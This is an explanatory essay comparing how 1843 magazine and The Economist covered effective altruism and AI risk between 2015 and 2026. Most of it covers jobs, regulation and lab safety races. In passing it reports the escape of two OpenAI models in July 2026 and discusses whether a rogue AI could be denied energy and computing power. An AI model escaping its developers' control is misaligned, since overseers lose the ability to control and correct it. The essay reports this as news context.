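Kinstler called effective altruism "a kind of church", and said it had become more centralised and controlled. Her best evidence was that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped create, had given at least $66m to five of the movement's organisations since 2017, with more than half going to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Researchers who doubted the movement's priorities therefore often depended on the same few funders as everyone else, which makes the warnings to Cremer and Kemp plausible even if nobody acted on them.

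She also found that the Centre monitored publicity closely. In 2020 it logged 137 "PR cases" and learned of 78% of interviews in advance. It tracked "risky actors", meaning people who might harm the movement's reputation. When Emile Torres, a critic of longtermism, announced plans to appear in a documentary on existential risk, the Centre sent talking points.

Much of this is ordinary public relations, though it is odd for a movement that prides itself on open inquiry. More seriously, Simon Jenkins, who founded a group in Birmingham, said that someone from the Centre phoned to tell him that his post on the community's Facebook forum had been deleted. He had asked whether lifting people out of poverty might increase animal suffering, because richer people eat more meat. Others told Kinstler that people affiliated with the Centre had asked them not to publish criticism. Many of her sources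 stayed anonymous because they feared losing grants or jobs.

A spokesman for the Centre denied that critics faced retaliation and said the Centre encouraged debate. Cremer's and Chugg's posts on the main forum partly support him, since both stayed up and people read them. Kinstler showed that a few organisations had a lot of influence over careers and publicity, but not that they could hide criticism.

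### FTX

1843 published the article on November 15th 2022, days after FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy. FTX had lent billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda, the firm that had interviewed Cremer. Bankman-Fried had given the movement more than $130m that year through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for longtermist projects. MacAskill and the rest of the fund's team resigned and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders.

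Kinstler had been hearing from disillusioned members for two years, so most of her criticism did not depend on the scandal. The collapse strengthened her point about money, because many of the funds Bankman-Fried supported could not pay the grants they had promised, and a movement with more donors would have suffered less.

The claim that effective altruism caused the collapse is harder to support. Bankman-Fried had said that he went into cryptocurrency only to make money quickly for the movement's goals, and Kinstler asked whether believing in his own good purpose had encouraged him to be reckless. MacAskill told her that strong longtermism does not justify doing harm. Her article does not show what Bankman-Fried was thinking when FTX lent out the money. She also described what he had done as a "gross financial miscalculation" and a lost gamble, which proved too generous, since a New York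 jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

### Replies from inside the movement

Several commenters on the movement's forum accepted much of the article. One, who knew the movement mainly from its writing, agreed that a few grantmakers had too much power, but called this a very hard problem and offered no remedy. This commenter also thought managing the movement's reputation would do hidden damage in the long run, and doubted anything would change, since earlier critics had made the same points to little effect. Another thought Kinstler was essentially right that the Centre treats publicity as a danger to contain.

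The disagreement was narrower, about how much longtermism matters to ordinary members. The same reader had often been surprised to meet members who held it less firmly than the movement's publications suggest. A commenter also blamed the Centre's caution with the press for giving a false impression, arguing that if only longtermist philosophers give interviews, the public will wrongly conclude that the whole movement is longtermist.

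Kinstler had also quoted a member's advice never to tell journalists that effective altruism is not a cult, because they would print it. One commenter thought this looked terrible. Another found it ironic to complain about the bad publicity, since Kinstler had criticised worrying about publicity.

### Features since 2022

The record of 1843's work on AI after Kinstler's article is incomplete. If the magazine has kept to the one long piece a week that its editor described to Tobitt, it has published around 200 since the start of 2023. Prize lists, interviews and newsletters give the titles or subjects of only a small fraction of these, none about an AI lab or an AI researcher. Such pieces may be missing from the prize lists only because the juries preferred other subjects. The known pieces include one on a doomsday cult's attempt to take over Fiji and an investigation into the deaths of miners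 at Buffelsfontein, which InPublishing listed among the 2026 Press Awards nominees for investigation of the year.

The Economist's special issue of July 2026 had AI on its cover and a separate set of long summer features. The four listed on its contents page were about Cuban doctors, prediction markets, coffee and a mayor accused of spying for China, and it is unclear whether 1843 produced them. 1843 may well have published features on AI in these years that are missing from this partial record.

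## How 1843's treatment of AI compares with The Economist's

1843 has written about AI only occasionally, but The Economist has published opinions on it in its leaders since at least 2015. The newspaper's news analysis, briefings (long unsigned articles that explain a subject) and guest essays signed by outsiders do not formally commit it to a view.

### Leaders before ChatGPT

The Economist took the fear of runaway AI seriously early on. In *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it wrote that dismissing the fear as science fiction seemed like self-deception, and that the question was "how to worry wisely". Its leader in May 2015 said that "full" AI was distant but that planning for it was prudent. It argued that this would be easier than it seemed, because people already lived with powerful entities whose interests differed from their own, such as government bureaucracies. Chace,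 in *The Economist’s curious articles on artificial intelligence*, called this claim outlandish.

The June 2016 leader *March of the machines* mentioned the worry that AI might get out of control, but its advice was about work. Studies put the share of American jobs at risk anywhere from under 10% to 47%. The Economist expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed in the long run, as earlier machines had, but warned that the transition could be traumatic. It wanted governments to help workers retrain and to tie benefits to people instead of employers. It admired Denmark, where firms can hire and fire easily and the state supports the unemployed while they retrain. It saw no case for a universal basic income without strong evidence that AI was eroding demand for labour.

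Parkin's cover story for 1843, published the following year, hardly overlaps with this, since he asked how to make machines behave well and The Economist asked how people would earn a living. The leader also appeared almost three years before Hodson's investigation, so it is a poor guide to what The Economist thought of DeepMind's ambitions in 2019.

### Worrying wisely, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. The Economist replied in April with a leader that reused its old phrase in its title, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023). It wrote that human extinction scenarios "should not be dismissed", but that all involved a lot of guesswork. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5%, and a quarter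 of respondents put it at zero.

The Economist gave several reasons for calm. A rogue AI would need energy, money and computing power, which people could deny it. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, was starting an AI company and stood to gain if his rivals stopped work. The Economist also said that experts tend to overstate the dangers in their own field. A science article in the same issue gave evidence for this last claim. The median AI expert in one study gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38%. These figures don't show which group was wrong.

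In its leader, The Economist called a pause an over-reaction and unenforceable. It judged the EU's proposed law, which set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, closest to the right approach, though too elaborate. It said companies should have to disclose how they train and monitor their systems, and submit to inspections. It added that a dedicated regulator might come later, along with treaties like those on nuclear weapons if plausible evidence of existential risk emerged. It also suggested that governments could set up a research body modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, to watch for such evidence.

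The Economist was more dismissive in August 2024. *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good*, an unsigned article that reads like a leader, welcomed laws against existing harms such as biased recruitment software and deepfake videos. It urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large models follow safety protocols and build in a "kill switch". It supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers but attributed the rest mostly to a "quasi-religious belief" in catastrophe. It argued mainly that nuclear and biological weapons require materials that governments tightly control. The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

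### Superintelligence in July 2025

A year later The Economist put superintelligence on its cover. The leader, *The economics of superintelligence* (2025), argued that Silicon Valley's predictions deserved thought even if the odds were modest, because the consequences would be so large. It did not claim that the predictions were likely to come true. It called an AI apocalypse a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme one) and complained that such risks had crowded out thinking about the more probable economic effects.

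The economic argument is that growth has depended on people to think of new technologies, and populations grow slowly. If AI could make discoveries itself, and its owners reinvested the profits in more computing power, each round of discoveries would speed up the next. Epoch AI, a research group, projected that annual growth would pass 20% once AI could do about 30% of tasks. Wages could fall in any job that a machine could do more cheaply, while the owners of AI took a rising share of income. The Economist expected governments to have to rethink taxes, education and civil rights, but did not say how.

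The briefing on growth, *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?* (2025), was more cautious. It included an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise global output by no more than 1-2% in total over a decade. That estimate assumed that AI could do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than workers, and relied partly on research from 2023, when AI was weaker. Investors did not seem to expect explosive growth either. Such growth should push up interest rates, but bond yields had fallen on average around the release of new models.

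The other briefing, *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety*, weakened two of The Economist's earlier arguments. In 2024 the magazine had relied on governments' control of dangerous materials, but the briefing reported that anyone could order modified DNA by mail, even though no AI could supply plutonium. The magazine had also trusted forecasters over AI experts in 2023. The briefing described a study in which the median forecaster expected AI to match a top team of virologists in 2034, but OpenAI's o3 model was already performing at that level when the researchers tested it. That mistake about capabilities is a reason to put less trust in the forecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

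### Jobs, Musk and a slowdown in 2026

The Economist returned to the subject of jobs in May 2026 with the leader *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). It wrote that the apocalypse was "not here yet" and that employment in rich countries was near a record high, but that governments should prepare a safety-net. This is close to its position of ten years earlier, though more urgent.

The Economist's view of catastrophic risk had changed more. *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in mid-2026, said that AI had not yet caused a calamity "but it might", and described the newest American models as extraordinarily good at hacking. It called for better regulation, partly because China's free models were catching up. It is unclear whether the article was a leader (an editorial).

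*Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (July 2026) expressed alarm. The Economist now expected the most advanced models to think better than people "soon", though it suggested that Musk's timetable of five years was too short. It called his plan for developers to vet one another, with governments stepping in against any that refused, "flimsy and self-serving", because it would leave the technology to a few men like him. It insisted on proper oversight but didn't describe what that would involve. The leader also mentioned the escape of two OpenAI models that month, which casts doubt on the 2023 argument that people could simply deny a rogue AI what it needs.

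In September the heads of several leading labs, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump were obstacles. The Economist reached a similar judgement in *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be* (2026), which Hindustan Times republished. It considered greater safety technically feasible but found American labs at odds with their government, and America at odds with China. The article ran as analysis in the International section, not as a leader. The next day Alex Hern, The Economist's AI writer, discussed on its daily podcast whether a pause was feasible.

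### Guest essays

The guest essays are closer in manner to 1843. In late 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compared the argument over AI to a religious schism. He wrote that one sect feared godlike machines, the other worshipped progress, and their quarrel had pushed practical questions aside. He wanted to hear from people outside Silicon Valley. A reader commenting on Farrell's website objected that he had invented factions and avoided the substance of the arguments.

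In July 2026 the publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that a company's structure indicates what kind of AI it will build. Elon Musk had kept roughly 85% of the votes when SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, went public, so nobody could easily correct him. O'Reilly described corporations as a kind of artificial intelligence that humanity had spent two centuries learning to control. The Economist had made a similar comparison in 2015 to reassure its readers, but O'Reilly meant to alarm them, because he thought the people building AI were removing those controls from their own companies.

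### Is AGI plausible?

The Economist called full AI distant in 2015 but later came to expect that machines would soon think better than people. 1843 has no comparable record. Parkin wrote about robots with particular jobs, such as driving and nursing, and took no position on AGI. Hodson reported that researchers doubted DeepMind's methods, yet he ended by imagining that Hassabis might succeed.

Kinstler came closest to an opinion when she accused longtermist philosophers of conjuring "imaginary crises". Five months later The Economist wrote that such scenarios should not be dismissed. The difference may reflect timing rather than a disagreement between the titles, since OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Kinstler's article appeared and many people changed their minds about AI that winter. The Economist's own attack on "quasi-religious" fears in 2024 was also closer to Kinstler's view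 than to its 2023 leader.

### Can labs govern themselves?

1843 and The Economist both doubt that AI companies will do enough about safety, but for different reasons. Hodson examined a single company and found that its safeguards might not survive its dependence on Google's money. The Economist looked at competition between companies. In 2023 it wrote that they lacked incentives to invest as much in safety as society might wish. Its 2025 briefing explained that a lab that slows its model down to make it safer may lose the race to a rival that doesn't. The briefing cited a report card that found only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were making "meaningful efforts" to assess large-scale risks.

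These explanations are compatible. An ethics board with real power over DeepMind might have restrained Google, but not OpenAI. An agreement among all the labs to slow down would still not settle who makes decisions inside each one. The Economist's leaders of April 2023, July 2025 and July 2026 did not mention the contract Hodson had uncovered, although it was a rare example of a lab trying to bind its owner.

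Neither Parkin nor Kinstler addressed the question directly. Parkin wrote about researchers who were trying to make machines behave well, whoever owned them, and Kinstler wrote about the donors and leaders of a movement.

### What should governments do?

The two publications differ most on policy. The Economist has recommended retraining, disclosure, inspections and a safety net, and has opposed a pause and a Californian law. None of the three features in 1843 proposed a law or a regulator. Hodson's reporting on DeepMind's health division could support a case for giving outside reviewers legal powers, but he did not make that case. Marcus's warning about fixed rules in Parkin's article concerned the rules inside a machine, so it is not evidence that he or Parkin favoured or opposed regulation.

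### Opinion or form?

If the two titles held different opinions, they should contradict each other when they address the same question at about the same time. The only real candidate is Kinstler's dismissal of AI risk, but ChatGPT was released between her article and The Economist's leader. 1843's opinion is also hard to identify, because it has no leaders, only three signed features by three writers.

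The form of the articles explains more. A feature writer can stop once readers understand the people and the conflict, while a leader writer has to take a side. The Economist's own briefings, which don't have to recommend anything either, support this explanation. The 2025 briefing on the dangers ended with sceptics wondering whether the labs were doing enough and cynics assuming that commercial pressure would stop them from doing so. Hodson's article left readers with much the same doubt and no remedy. Farrell's essay likewise resembles Kinstler's article more than it resembles any of the leaders.

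Form does not explain every difference, since the July 2025 leader offered almost no policy and Farrell ended with a recommendation when he could have just described the quarrel. Subject matters too. Hodson could not have written about who controlled DeepMind without considering whether its safeguards would hold, but he could easily leave out what Parliament should do.

The publication dates matter at least as much. In August 2024 The Economist doubted that large models could kill people or do physical damage, yet within two years it was warning of a possible calamity. That change is bigger than any difference of opinion between its leaders and 1843's three features, which all appeared before ChatGPT.
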